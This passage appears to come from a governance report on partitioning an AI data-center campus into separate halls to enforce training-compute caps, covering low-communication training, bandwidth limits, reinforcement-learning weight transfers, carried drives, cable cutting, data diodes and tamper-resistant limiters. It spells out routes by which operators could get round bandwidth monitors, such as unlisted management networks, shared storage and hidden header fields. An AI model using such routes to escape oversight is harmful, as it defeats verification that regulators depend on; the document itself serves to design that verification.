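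Updates can be compressed well below 4 bits per parameter. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model in which each learner sent only 64 of every 4,096 update values, at 2 bits each. Each learner adds most of what it left out to its next update, so that information arrives late instead of being lost. Including 12 bits to identify each value's position, the method sends about 0.22 bits per parameter. This would shrink an update for a 2-trillion-parameter model from 1 TB at 4 bits to about 55 GB. If each hall of the reference campus downloaded the other three halls' updates every 30 steps, as in *Covenant-72B*, it would receive about 4.4 Gbit/s. That is about a third of the traffic in the 12 Gbit/s example, even though the halls exchange updates three times as often.

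The Covenant run shows how loosely connected the learners can be. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, and they could join or leave freely. They exchanged updates by uploading them to and downloading them from commercial cloud storage, with no direct connections between participants. After every 20 minutes of training, communication took 70 seconds on average, so the GPUs were computing about 94.5 percent of the time.

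The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but it did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the models were trained on different data. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it shows that the method works but not that it can produce a frontier model.

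#### The gap to frontier models

The largest model in published low-communication experiments appears to have 107 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues trained it with DiLoCoX, which splits each copy of the model across several machines by pipeline parallelism. While the copies train, the network carries their changes from the previous round. DiLoCoX also adjusts compression and the number of local steps as training progresses.

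Over a 1 Gbit/s network, DiLoCoX trained 357 times faster than ordinary data-parallel training, with what Qi and colleagues describe as negligible harm to the model. That 1 Gbit/s was enough for a model of this size is more useful to know than the speedup, which is so large mainly because the ordinary method is extremely slow on such a network.

The 2-trillion-parameter model that Salpekar and colleagues mention is about 19 times as large as the DiLoCoX model. DeepSeek-R1, an openly published model, has 671 billion parameters, six times as many as the DiLoCoX model. Leading AI companies often keep the size of their newest models secret, so outsiders can't measure the gap exactly.

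The gap in computing power is even wider. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the Covenant run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. One hall of the reference campus, with accelerators as fast as H100s running at half their 8-bit speed, could do that in about an hour. No published experiment has used learners close to the size of a hall. Douillard and colleagues simulated millions of chips but used on the order of a thousand for actual training.

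Other results are negative. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* explains that more local steps lead to a worse model because the copies drift further apart and averaging them works less well. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, review earlier experiments that fit this pattern. A model with 150 million parameters did about as well with 500 local steps as with ordinary training, while one with 1.1 billion did slightly worse at 125 steps and worse still at 500. Douillard and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which a version of DiLoCo did worse than data-parallel training.

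This leaves some doubt about whether four halls could train a frontier model over a low-bandwidth link without losing quality. An authority should nevertheless assume that they could. Operators would face a tighter limit than necessary if that assumption were wrong, but wrongly assuming the opposite would make the partition worthless, and the company that discovered this would have a strong incentive not to publish it.

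### A bandwidth limit for pods of 128 chips

The best-known attempt to turn such figures into a limit is by Scher and Thiergart, who consider pods of 128 H100 GPUs, much smaller than a hall. They want a limit that leaves enough bandwidth for inference but far too little for joint training. They base it on Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained mostly in groups of this size.

For training, they calculate that one gradient in 16 bits is about 812 GB. Each pod has to send that much and receive that much at every step, and a step took about 6.2 seconds, so each pod needs 131 GB/s in each direction. They assume that a central server adds up the gradients, so the ring factor does not apply.

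The inference estimate starts from Meta's report that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens of input per second. At that rate, a pod of 128 would read about 40,000. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one, and incoming text needs 85 KB/s per pod. Writing text is slower than reading it, so outgoing text needs only about 17 KB/s. Training therefore takes about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

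Low-communication training narrows this difference considerably. Scher and Thiergart assume that the pods exchange data 100 times less often and compress it a hundredfold, so each sends 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. They think this combination is probably possible but call their adjustment rough. The hundredfold compression came from an experiment in fine-tuning, which modifies a finished model, and nobody had shown that both savings could be combined in full. The Covenant run has since reduced traffic by a factor of about 2,200 compared with a 16-bit exchange at every step, less than the factor of 10,000 that Scher and Thiergart assume.

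The proposed limit is 1 Mbit/s, or 125 KB/s, in each direction. Inference fits within this limit, while low-communication training would run about 100 times slower than it needs to. The figure is meant to illustrate the method. At that speed, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so operators would need occasional periods of high bandwidth, perhaps once every 48 hours. Images and video could also exceed the limit.

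Scher and Thiergart also consider pipeline parallelism between pods, which would then exchange intermediate results for every token instead of whole gradients. With a 125 KB/s link and a model designed for the purpose, 128 pods could process about 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the traffic a further hundredfold would raise this to 1,250, still about 2,000 times slower than the Llama run. Pipeline traffic grows with the number of tokens, so halls with a low-bandwidth connection would do better with DiLoCo, which needs the same bandwidth however much text the learners process between exchanges.

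### The July 2026 prototype

In July 2026, MIRI published the results of a small test of such a limit. Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin rented two Azure machines, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and connected them by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. A small program on each machine counted the data passing between them and sent the figures to a database every 15 seconds.

They then ran three kinds of work on the machines. For ordinary training, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a smaller Mixtral model. For inference, they generated text, images and short videos. For low-communication training, they used DiLoCo on the Llama model, with one exchange every 500 steps.

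| Work | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo | almost none, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Generating text | about 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | up to about 700 KB/s |

DiLoCo reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts were still easy to distinguish from inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a limit of 1 MB/s and an alert when more than 2 GB pass within an hour. All three kinds of inference stayed below 1 MB/s once the machines had loaded the model.

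The test confirms the basic idea, since a simple counter could tell these jobs apart. It is weaker evidence that the limit would stop someone trying to get around it. DiLoCo was identifiable by its bursts of traffic, and MIRI did not test Streaming DiLoCo, which would have spread them out. With 10-second steps, two learners training an 8-billion-parameter model and exchanging 4-bit fragments over every 500 steps would need only 0.8 MB/s. That is below the limit, although at 2.9 GB an hour it would trigger the alert. The limit would still prevent joint training of a 2-trillion-parameter model, because a single exchange at 1 MB/s would take more than 11 days.

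MIRI lists many other limitations. The owner of the machines controls the monitoring software and could easily falsify its reports. The software watched only the main network connection, and its 15-second samples could miss short transfers. Results from four GPUs and models of this size are weak evidence about a production cluster. Some training methods, such as reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, may also need much less traffic than pretraining.

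Modern inference may need more traffic than the proposed limits allow. The prototype's estimate assumes up to 10,000 tokens per second for each GPU and two bytes per token, so a group of 72 GPUs would need up to about 1.4 MB/s. This is 11 times the limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed in 2024 for a larger group, and it also exceeds the prototype's own limit of 1 MB/s. Traffic needs have grown because inference has become much faster.

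### The same limit at the scale of a hall

A pod limit works because a pod is only about large enough to run one copy of a large model, so its inference traffic is small compared with the size of the model. Inference traffic grows with the number of chips, because each chip adds its own stream of tokens. But a learner exchanges one copy of the model however many chips it has, so training traffic does not grow.

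A hall of the reference campus has enough accelerators for 1,000 pods of 128. At Scher and Thiergart's inference figure of 85 KB/s per pod, the hall would need about 85 MB/s for tokens, which is 6.5 times the 13.1 MB/s they estimate for low-communication training. They don't extend their calculation to groups of this size, so this comparison multiplies their inference figure by 1,000. The two kinds of traffic are equal at about 154 pods, or 20,000 accelerators, but at only about 650 accelerators with MIRI's newer inference figure.

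A larger model needs more training traffic, so the outcome depends on what the halls are training and how well they compress it:

| Use of one hall with 128,000 accelerators | Traffic in one direction |
|---|---|
| Joint training, 405 billion parameters, Scher and Thiergart's assumptions | 0.1 Gbit/s |
| Joint training, 2 trillion parameters, same assumptions | 0.5 Gbit/s |
| Inference, Scher and Thiergart's figure | 0.7 Gbit/s |
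| Joint training, 2 trillion parameters, 4 bits every 100 steps | 12 Gbit/s |
| Inference, MIRI's figure | 20 Gbit/s |

With the older inference figure, a limit just above 0.7 Gbit/s would stop joint training that uses the 4-bit method but not joint training that uses the stronger compression. With the newer figure, a limit that allowed full use of the hall for inference would also allow joint training with either method. A limit on volume alone therefore cannot reliably allow inference while preventing joint training at the scale of a hall, though it can easily do so for a pod.

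Rearranging the formula gives how often the halls could exchange updates under a given limit. The table below is calculated for four halls, 2 trillion parameters and 10-second steps. The last column uses the hundredfold compression that Scher and Thiergart assume.

| Limit per hall | Steps between exchanges, 4 bits | Steps between exchanges, hundredfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | 48 | 2 |
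| 1 Gbit/s | 1,200 | 48 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 12,000 | 480 |
| 10 Mbit/s | 120,000 | 4,800 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 1.2 million | 48,000 |

The experiments described above used at most 500 local steps. The 25 Gbit/s threshold in MIRI's draft treaty would therefore be far too high for a hall, and even 1 Gbit/s would allow joint training with strong compression. At 100 Mbit/s, joint training would be at the edge of what researchers have tested. A limit of 10 Mbit/s would leave a wide margin, but the hall would have to serve its users through a link slower than many home internet connections.

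A hall can contribute to joint training only if it sends out its updates, so it would help to limit each direction separately. The authority could leave incoming traffic fairly free and restrict what goes out. At Scher and Thiergart's rate of 17 KB/s per pod, a hall would generate about 136 Mbit/s of text. They expect compression could reduce tokens from 17 bits to less than one, which would bring a hall below 10 Mbit/s. But a limit that low would work only for text generated at 2024 speeds. If each GPU generated 10,000 tokens per second, even one bit per token would add up to 1.3 Gbit/s.

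The authority could instead impose pod limits inside each hall, where the difference between inference and training is still large. That would prevent joint training between halls, but it would also stop each hall from training a large model by itself, which partition is supposed to allow. If the halls keep their internal fabric, inspectors need to know both what passes through the gateway, each hall's one metered connection to the outside, and how much.

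## Joint work that needs almost no link

Halls can do some joint work by sending mainly ordinary text through a gateway. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts (called rollouts), and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating rollouts is inference, which halls can do separately, so three halls of the reference campus could generate and score rollouts while the fourth updated the model.

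In such a system, rollouts and their scores go to the machines that update the model, and new parameters come back (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *SparseRL-Sync*). The generating halls never calculate gradients, so they have no training updates to exchange with each other.

### Text out, weights back

The updating hall's speed limits how much text the other halls can usefully send. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to learn from it. If one hall's accelerators were as fast as H100s running at half their 8-bit speed, it could learn from about 10 million tokens per second with a model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token. At two bytes per token, the other three halls together would send about 0.17 Gbit/s.

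Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the model's parameters for each token. If that fraction were one in 32, the updating hall could learn from 32 times as many tokens, and each generating hall would send up to 1.8 Gbit/s. By MIRI's figures, a hall might need 20 Gbit/s for inference, which is still far more.

According to *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), generation takes over 70 percent of the time in practice, because accelerators run less efficiently when they generate text. Three generating halls and one updating hall are therefore about the right proportion, even though updating takes more operations.

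The flow of new parameters would be much larger if the updating hall sent the whole model each time. At 16 bits per value, a copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model takes up 4 TB. But very little of that copy changes in one step. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain that the usual 16-bit format cannot represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a value. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters so little that about 99 percent of the stored values round to the same number as before. The updating machines keep a more precise copy, where small changes add up, and send a value only when its rounded version changes. The generating machines end up with exactly the same model as they would after a full transfer.

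Four sets of figures show the saving:

| Source | Parameters | Full copy | Changes only | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | 14 GB | 0.14 GB | reference model |
| Jiang and colleagues | 120 billion | 247 GB | 5.9 GB | test with 3 percent of values changed |
| Hu and colleagues | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 31 GB | calculation, before compression |
| Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) | 1.04 trillion | about 2,080 GB | "a handful of gigabytes" | production run |

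Jiang and colleagues chose 3 percent as a difficult case. They measured changes of 0.6 to 1.2 percent per step at the start of training in six models, and about 2 percent somewhat later in two models.

With compression, Hu and colleagues need about 3.2 bytes for each changed value, including its position. If 1 percent of the values change, an update to the 2-trillion-parameter model takes up 64 GB. The average rate at which each generating hall must receive data then depends on how often the model changes:

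| Time between updates | Full copy | Changes only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 320 Gbit/s | 5.1 Gbit/s |
| 1,000 seconds | 32 Gbit/s | 0.5 Gbit/s |
| 10,000 seconds | 3.2 Gbit/s | 0.05 Gbit/s |

Long intervals are realistic for difficult tasks. Jiang and colleagues cite a system for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. Generating the rollouts for one step took 12,202 seconds, or 87 percent of the step, so the whole step lasted almost four hours. A faster method cut generation to 8,267 seconds, but updates were still well over two hours apart.

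Coarser number formats reduce the flow further. Hu and colleagues found that only 0.07 percent of values changed at 8-bit precision in one model with 30 billion parameters. At that rate, an update for 2 trillion parameters would be about 4 GB, which a 10 Mbit/s link could deliver in an hour.

These flows weaken the case for restricting a hall's outgoing traffic while leaving its incoming traffic fairly free. A generating hall receives parameters and sends out text, just as it would when serving customers. Only the updating hall has to send parameters. It can send each update once to a shared store or relay, so its outgoing traffic does not have to grow with the number of generating halls.

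### A production run across continents

Cursor, which makes programming software, has already done this at nearly the scale of a leading model. It made Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. The training job used accelerators in three regions. After every step, the training machines uploaded the changed weights to cloud storage, and inference clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them. The inference clusters had no direct connection to the training machines.

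On Cursor's own programming benchmark, the finished model scored 61.3, against 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Part of the gain came from additional pretraining before reinforcement learning, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the distributed work, but they do show that the method can produce a competitive model.

Companies have commercial reasons to improve such systems. *TensorHub* (2026) describes using spare inference machines in a second data center as a production scenario. *RLBoost* (2025) notes that generating machines may have only the slower front-end network, even in the same data center as the training cluster. In the TensorHub test, only the first group of generating machines had to wait for a copy from the other data center, and the rest then got it locally.

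Slow links still cause delays. Wei (2026) gives an example in which a full copy of the model takes 128 seconds to cross a 1 Gbit/s link, although the machines need only 45 seconds to generate a batch of rollouts. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a run across distant sites in which each transfer of a 32-billion-parameter model took 14 minutes on average. Sending only the changes removes most of this delay. If developers send full copies instead, they have to let the generating halls use an older version of the model, and training becomes less stable if that version is too old.

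Training a mixture-of-experts model may also require sending more than text. Cursor's inference machines send a record of which experts the model used for every token in every layer, so that the training machines can use the same ones. If a model used eight experts in each of 60 layers, this would add 480 numbers per token and could raise the flow from each hall to over 400 Gbit/s. A developer with a slow gateway would have to compress this data heavily or accept noisier training without it.

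The quality of earlier distributed work is also uncertain. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that INTELLECT-2, which a decentralised project trained from an existing model using reinforcement learning, seemed to perform worse than that model. They could not tell whether the distributed method or a more general problem with reinforcement learning was responsible.

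### How much of training can move to other halls

The effect on a facility cap depends on how much of a model's training is reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17 percent of the computing time in the development pipeline it examines, excluding data generated in advance. The share at the largest companies may be higher. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it used ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3, but that ratio doesn't give reinforcement learning's share of either model's total.

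Suppose one hall would need 100 days to make a model by itself, and an undivided campus of four halls would need 25. If reinforcement learning were 17 percent of the work, help from the other three halls during that stage would cut the total to about 87 days. If it were half the work, the total would be about 63 days. Partition would still slow development considerably in both cases, because the hall would have to do the pretraining alone.

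A developer who already has a suitable base model can skip most of that work. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model. It attributes 18 months of improvement to later training, especially more reinforcement learning. In the extreme case, where reinforcement learning is the whole job and generation takes three quarters of the machine time, four separate halls could finish about as fast as the undivided campus.

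That is the most the other halls can help. If generation becomes more efficient, the updating hall becomes the bottleneck and extra rollouts add little. Epoch AI also cautions that there is little data on how reinforcement learning improves with more computing power.

Several halls might also share the work of updating the model. Miahi and Belilovsky adapted DiLoCo to reinforcement learning by sending only the changes large enough to affect the next calculation. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this cut each exchange from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. At the same ratio, a 2-trillion-parameter model would need about 460 GB per exchange. With one exchange every eight steps and 1,000 seconds per step, traffic would average about 0.5 Gbit/s. The method matched ordinary DiLoCo on mathematics problems, but with models hundreds of times smaller than this example.

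### Data made in one hall for another

Halls can also cooperate through synthetic data. One hall uses a finished model, which needs no further updates, to write solutions, explanations or other text, and another trains a new model on that text. The two halls don't have to run on the same schedule, and one large transfer can replace thousands of small ones.

A trillion tokens, nearly as many as the Covenant run used for its 72-billion-parameter model, take up 2 TB at two bytes per token. A 1 Gbit/s gateway could carry them in less than five hours.

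Generation can also be quick. At Scher and Thiergart's 2024 rate for writing text, one hall could produce a trillion tokens in about 35 hours. At MIRI's upper figure of 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, it would take 13 minutes. A large model working through difficult problems would be much slower, and the hall would discard many of its answers.

Synthetic data may let a model learn more from each token, because other halls have already selected good examples or worked out the solutions. The hall training the model gains no computing power and still has to process every token itself. A training run can therefore stay within a cap on its operations and still produce a more capable model.

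Models trained on generated data can pick up the generating model's mistakes, and a large collection may be less varied than its size suggests. Checking answers automatically helps in mathematics and programming but is harder for open-ended questions. Another option is to send the generating model's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. But with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, each token of text would require 256 KB, and a trillion tokens would not fit on any practical number of drives.

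### Models trained apart and merged

Two or more halls could use model merging, in which they start with the same model, train their copies on different data, and average the parameters at the end. Each hall would need to send its finished copy only once.

The copies would drift much further apart than in DiLoCo. If they merged only at the end of a 91-day run with 10-second steps, they would train for about 786,000 steps without an exchange. That is more than 1,500 times the longest interval in the experiments on low-communication pretraining, and one model already did worse at that longest interval. The experiments did not measure the loss at 786,000 steps, but they do not support treating one final merge as a substitute for joint pretraining.

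Merging is more plausible after a shorter stage of additional training. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 percent of a model's parameters between saved versions. Copies that change so little should stay closer together. Each hall might then improve one skill, such as programming or mathematics, before the developer combines the results. Averaging can still weaken what each copy learned, since two halls may change the same parameter in opposite directions. The developer can avoid that by keeping the models separate and sending each request to the appropriate one, but would then have a group of specialists rather than one jointly trained model.

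### Drives carried between halls

People could carry all of this data between halls on drives instead of sending it over a cable. A model with 2 trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 1 TB and fits on one ordinary drive. The complete training state would be up to 12 TB, based on Patel and Nishball's figures for memory, and would fit on a few drives.

| Data | Size | Time through 100 Mbit/s | Time through 10 Mbit/s |
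|---|---|---|---|
| One reinforcement-learning update | 64 GB | 1.4 hours | 14 hours |
| Model at 4 bits | 1 TB | 22 hours | 9 days |
| One trillion tokens of text | 2 TB | 44 hours | 19 days |
| Complete training state | 12 TB | 11 days | 111 days |

Carrying a 1 TB drive between halls once a day is equivalent to an average connection of 93 Mbit/s, about nine times a gateway limit of 10 Mbit/s. Neighbouring halls may be a few hundred metres apart, so carrying the drive between them takes minutes, and most of the delay comes from copying the data.

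With 10-second steps, an exchange every 500 steps would require a delivery to every hall about every 83 minutes, or 17 times a day. Synthetic data and a final merge need far fewer deliveries. Limiting only network traffic therefore still allows the slowest forms of cooperation, so the rules for a partition have to cover the movement of people and goods as well as cables.

### What a cap can still limit

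The capacity of a single hall still limits pretraining. If the gateway limit prevents low-communication training and inspectors control storage at the door, the reference campus would take four times as long to pretrain a model as it would undivided. More generally, Kryś and colleagues argue that distributed training changes how developers can use computing power, but they still need just as much of it.

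The authority could also prohibit halls from generating rollouts or synthetic data for a training run elsewhere, or count the computing power they use for it towards that run's limit. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining but acknowledge that international rules may eventually have to cover inference and later stages of training. Either rule would require inspectors to know what a hall's text is for, since the same solution to a programming problem could go to a customer or into a training set.

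The flow of new parameters is easier to recognise. A hall that serves customers needs a new model only occasionally, while the reinforcement-learning experiments of Hu and colleagues and of Miahi and Belilovsky ran for 400 to 500 steps, each of which changed the parameters. MIRI suggests sending model weights first to a server that the inspectors trust, where they can check the model before it enters the cluster. If that were the only way to load weights, the authority could limit how often a hall changed its model. An allowance of 1 TB a month would cover one complete 2-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, or about 15 updates of 64 GB. The developer could combine several steps into one update, but would then generate rollouts with older versions of the model.

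Without rules on workloads and storage, a cap would still slow the pretraining of new base models but would do much less to slow the improvement of existing ones. It would also give less protection against a sudden attempt to build a far more capable model. The owners would have to reconnect the halls to pretrain at full speed, but they could use all four for reinforcement learning without changing the cabling.

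## Cutting and sealing the links

A limit on traffic between halls works only if it covers every route by which data can leave a hall. If the limit is 10 Mbit/s, one forgotten 1 Gbit/s office cable could carry a hundred times the permitted amount. The owner therefore has to list every route before anyone cuts a cable. The owner and the authority can then decide which connections to cut and which one to leave open, and seal the rest.

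### Every path between two halls

*Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026), a white paper from Netris, which sells software for keeping tenants apart, describes four kinds of network in a typical AI data center. NVLink ends at the rack, so it does not connect one hall to another. The backend network, which carries gradients, and the front-end network, which carries storage and outside traffic, both cross between halls. Operators use the fourth, the management network, to switch machines on, install software and repair faults. It often shares the front end's cables and is separated only logically, though some sites build it as a physically separate network.

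The management network is easy to overlook because it is slower than the others. A management port typically runs at 1 Gbit/s. With four accelerators per machine, one hall of the reference campus has 32,000 machines, whose management ports could together send 32 Tbit/s, more than six times what ordinary data-parallel training across the campus needs. The switches above those ports would normally let through much less, but low-communication training needs only about 12 Gbit/s. MIRI's prototype did not monitor management networks, and its developers acknowledge that a complete monitor would have to.

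Two halls can also exchange data through shared storage. In NVIDIA's reference layout, the storage for all the compute halls sits in a central area next to the control machines. One hall could save its model update there and another could read it, as the participants in the Covenant run did with commercial cloud storage.

Cooling equipment, power meters, fire alarms, door locks and security cameras often send data to one control room for the whole campus. Most produce very little data, but they may be connected by ordinary Ethernet cables that could carry far more.

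Each hall may have its own outside lines, leased from telecoms companies. These lines can meet at an exchange in the nearest city or in a cloud company's data center, connecting the halls even if the lines leave the campus in opposite directions. Trunk cables also tend to contain spare fibres, and old ducts may hold cables that are missing from the current drawings.

Radio can link halls without cables. Wi-Fi and mobile phone signals pass through doors and windows, and a pair of rooftop dishes can carry several gigabits per second between buildings. Lucid Computing would have inspectors open the GPU machines, at least at the start, to look for undeclared network components, especially wireless ones.

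The last path for data out of a hall is through the door, on drives that people could carry or in whole machines that leave for repair. *Memory Wipes*, a report on erasing AI hardware by the engineering company Amodo Design, gives the storage of one GB200 system as 15 TB. A 2-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes up 4 TB, so a copy would fit easily.

Amodo Design proposes making the machine fill its entire memory with data that the inspector can predict, then requesting random pieces of it under a tight time limit. A machine that had kept other data could not answer in time. The company estimates that erasing a GB200 system this way would take over 24 hours with its drives, which write slowly, and about 43 minutes without them. The drives could therefore stay in the hall while the rest of the machine goes out for repair.

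### From software settings to empty ducts

The least drastic way to cut the links is to change the network settings. On an Ethernet network, the operator can give each tenant a separate routing table, so the switches have no route from one tenant's machines to another's. On InfiniBand, the other common type of backend network, two adapters can communicate only if they belong to the same partition. With Netris's software, an operator defines once which servers belong to which tenant, and the software then changes the settings on every network. The company says that adding, resizing or removing a tenant takes minutes.

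A software cut costs very little and leaves every machine and cable usable. Netris calls it hard isolation because the switches enforce it, but whoever administers the switches can remove it. It can also fail by accident. Netris warns that the separation is briefly incomplete because different networks apply changes at different speeds, and that separately managed settings diverge over the months.

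Software settings are more useful for rehearsing the cut. The operator can use them to isolate the halls for a week or two and see what stops working. If the cooling system in one hall loses contact with its controller, the inventory was missing a path or a shared service, and the operator can restore the connection while engineers build a replacement.

Some campuses have optical circuit switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to send light from one fibre to another. Google uses them in its TPU clusters. Turning the mirrors away interrupts the light, so no setting on an ordinary network switch can get data across, and everything else remains usable. But another command can turn the mirrors back. Campuses that already have these switches can cut the links at no extra cost, but buying them for a partition would make little sense because they are designed to make reconnecting fibres easy.

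The next option is to unplug the transceivers, the small modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. If each hall has 23 Pbit/s of capacity to the campus core, it needs about 28,000 links of 800 Gbit/s. Each link has a transceiver at both ends, so the four halls and the core have about 228,000 transceivers in total. If each technician removes one module a minute, 20 technicians would need about 24 working hours to unplug all the modules in one hall.

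The modules remain undamaged, and the owner can sell them or use them elsewhere. SemiAnalysis describes buildings as islands of compute, with cheaper copper or short-range optical connections inside and longer-range transceiver modules between them. On such a campus, the type of module shows which links leave the building. Module type is a less useful guide in a 250 MW hall, which is large enough to need many longer-range modules internally. Anyone who wanted to reconnect the hall could use modules already inside it.

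*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* mentions a harsher measure, unplugging the cables between racks to slow the exchange of gradients. That would also stop each hall from training a large model by itself. A partition cuts only the cables that leave the hall.

The owner can also remove the core switches. AMD's reference design for GPU clusters describes some networks with three tiers of switches as suitable for a campus. If the lower two tiers serve the individual halls and the third joins them, removing the third leaves every hall with a complete network. The core of the reference campus would need about 1,800 switches of 51.2 Tbit/s each. The owner can resell them, so the cost is mainly labour and any loss on the sale. A flat network like Microsoft's at Fairwater has no separate core to remove, so the owner would have to re-lay cables first.

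Removing the core still leaves the trunk cables from all four halls ending in the same room, a few metres apart, where a technician could join them with short patch cables. To prevent that, a crew has to cut the trunk cables.

There are far fewer cables than transceivers. An 800 Gbit/s link uses between two and sixteen fibres, depending on the type of transceiver, so each hall has between 57,000 and 455,000 fibres to the core. The largest trunk cables contain 6,912 fibres, so between 9 and 66 of them would be enough for one hall, and a crew could cut them all in a day or so. The equipment at both ends remains usable, but the owner loses the cable. It is better to take out a long section than to make a single cut, because a single cut leaves two ends close enough to splice back together.

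The best option is for the crew to pull the whole cable out of its duct, because the owner then has to buy and install new cable before reconnecting the halls. Ducts often hold other cables, including fire-alarm lines and perhaps the hall's own outside connection, and the crew has to move those first. Afterwards, someone has to plug the empty duct at both ends.

The methods take different amounts of time to undo, from seconds to reset a mirror to weeks or more to refill an empty duct. They also work well in sequence. After the software rehearsal, the owner copies shared data into each hall, installs separate control machines and stops all joint jobs. Technicians then unplug the transceivers, take out the core switches and remove the trunk cables. If something goes wrong early on, the owner can still reverse the work easily.

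The labour to cut the links should cost little compared with the campus. Duplicate equipment will probably cost more, since each hall needs its own storage, control machines, building controls and outside connection. The owner also can no longer use spare accelerators in one hall for a large job in another, or fall back on a neighbouring hall's storage when one hall's storage fails.

### Why cutting cable on the campus is not enough

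Each hall needs a gateway to answer customers' requests, because inference keeps most of the campus profitable after a partition. A hall with no connection could still train a model, and staff could carry the result out on a drive.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes 100 Gbit/s as a typical speed for a link at the edge of a data center. If each hall keeps one such link, it has about eight times the 12 Gbit/s needed for low-communication training of the 2-trillion-parameter model. The halls can then exchange their updates through cloud storage in another state, so removing every cable between the buildings would not slow the run.

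The limit has to apply to all traffic through the gateway, whatever its destination. Blocking only traffic addressed to the neighbouring halls doesn't help, because any outside server can relay data to them and encryption hides what the data are for.

#### One-way links

A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction. The simplest kind is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software can send anything back. Ordinary internet protocols require the receiver to confirm each delivery. Since a diode can't carry confirmations, the sender has to add redundant data so that the receiver can repair errors without a retransmission.

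RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes diodes and strict internal partitioning to protect model weights and customer data from theft. RAND believes such centers can be built with proven technology, but says their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

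A partitioned hall could use data diodes without adopting the whole RAND design. An outgoing diode could send temperatures and alarms to the campus control room, and an incoming one could load models at high speed without creating a fast route for data to leave. For fire alarms, an electrical contact that is either open or closed would be even safer, because it can carry hardly any information.

Inference needs traffic in both directions, so diodes can't replace a limit on volume. They also do little against reinforcement learning spread over several halls, so the authority has to limit how much model data may enter a hall as well as how fast any data may leave.

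#### Meters and limiters

A meter counts the data passing through a gateway, and a limiter delays or drops data that exceeds the permitted rate. Both are standard network functions, but deciding who controls them is difficult. In MIRI's prototype, the owner controlled the monitor. MIRI suggests that secure hardware could confirm that the monitor's reports are genuine, but someone would still have to check that the monitor covers every link.

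A hall's limiter should therefore be a separate box in a locked room where the outside line enters. For two parties that distrust each other, Lucid Computing proposes installing two limiters in series, one made by each party. Data then pass only at the lower of the two rates, so neither party can secretly raise the limit by tampering with its own device.

Limiters can also sit much deeper in the hall. According to MIRI, Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 that limits bandwidth at each tray, the sliding unit that holds a few accelerators, using a separate processor for network traffic called a data processing unit (DPU). In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, the DPU has dedicated connections to the tray's backend network cards for managing them. A tray limiter might use the same connections to cover the training network.

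A hall of the reference campus would need 32,000 such limiters. They would have to restrict only traffic leaving the hall, since each hall is supposed to keep its own fabric. As a second barrier, they could catch traffic on a cable that the inventory missed. But they are complicated chips inside the owner's machines, so inspectors would have more reason to trust one box at the wall.

Cankaya and colleagues address the problem of trust with a Secure Gateway Device, which all traffic between a data center and the outside world must pass through. The device computes a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. The inspectors keep the hashes and can later ask the owner, who keeps the data, for a sample. They check the sample against its hash and have a secure facility examine it, without seeing it themselves.

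The device also removes places where the owner could hide a message. It overwrites network header fields that a sender can normally set freely, and it changes the timing of packets. The replacement values must be random, and anyone who chose them alone could use them to send a message, so both sides commit to numbers in advance and then combine them. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the device sends to the inspectors. The design does not require a processor that both sides trust.

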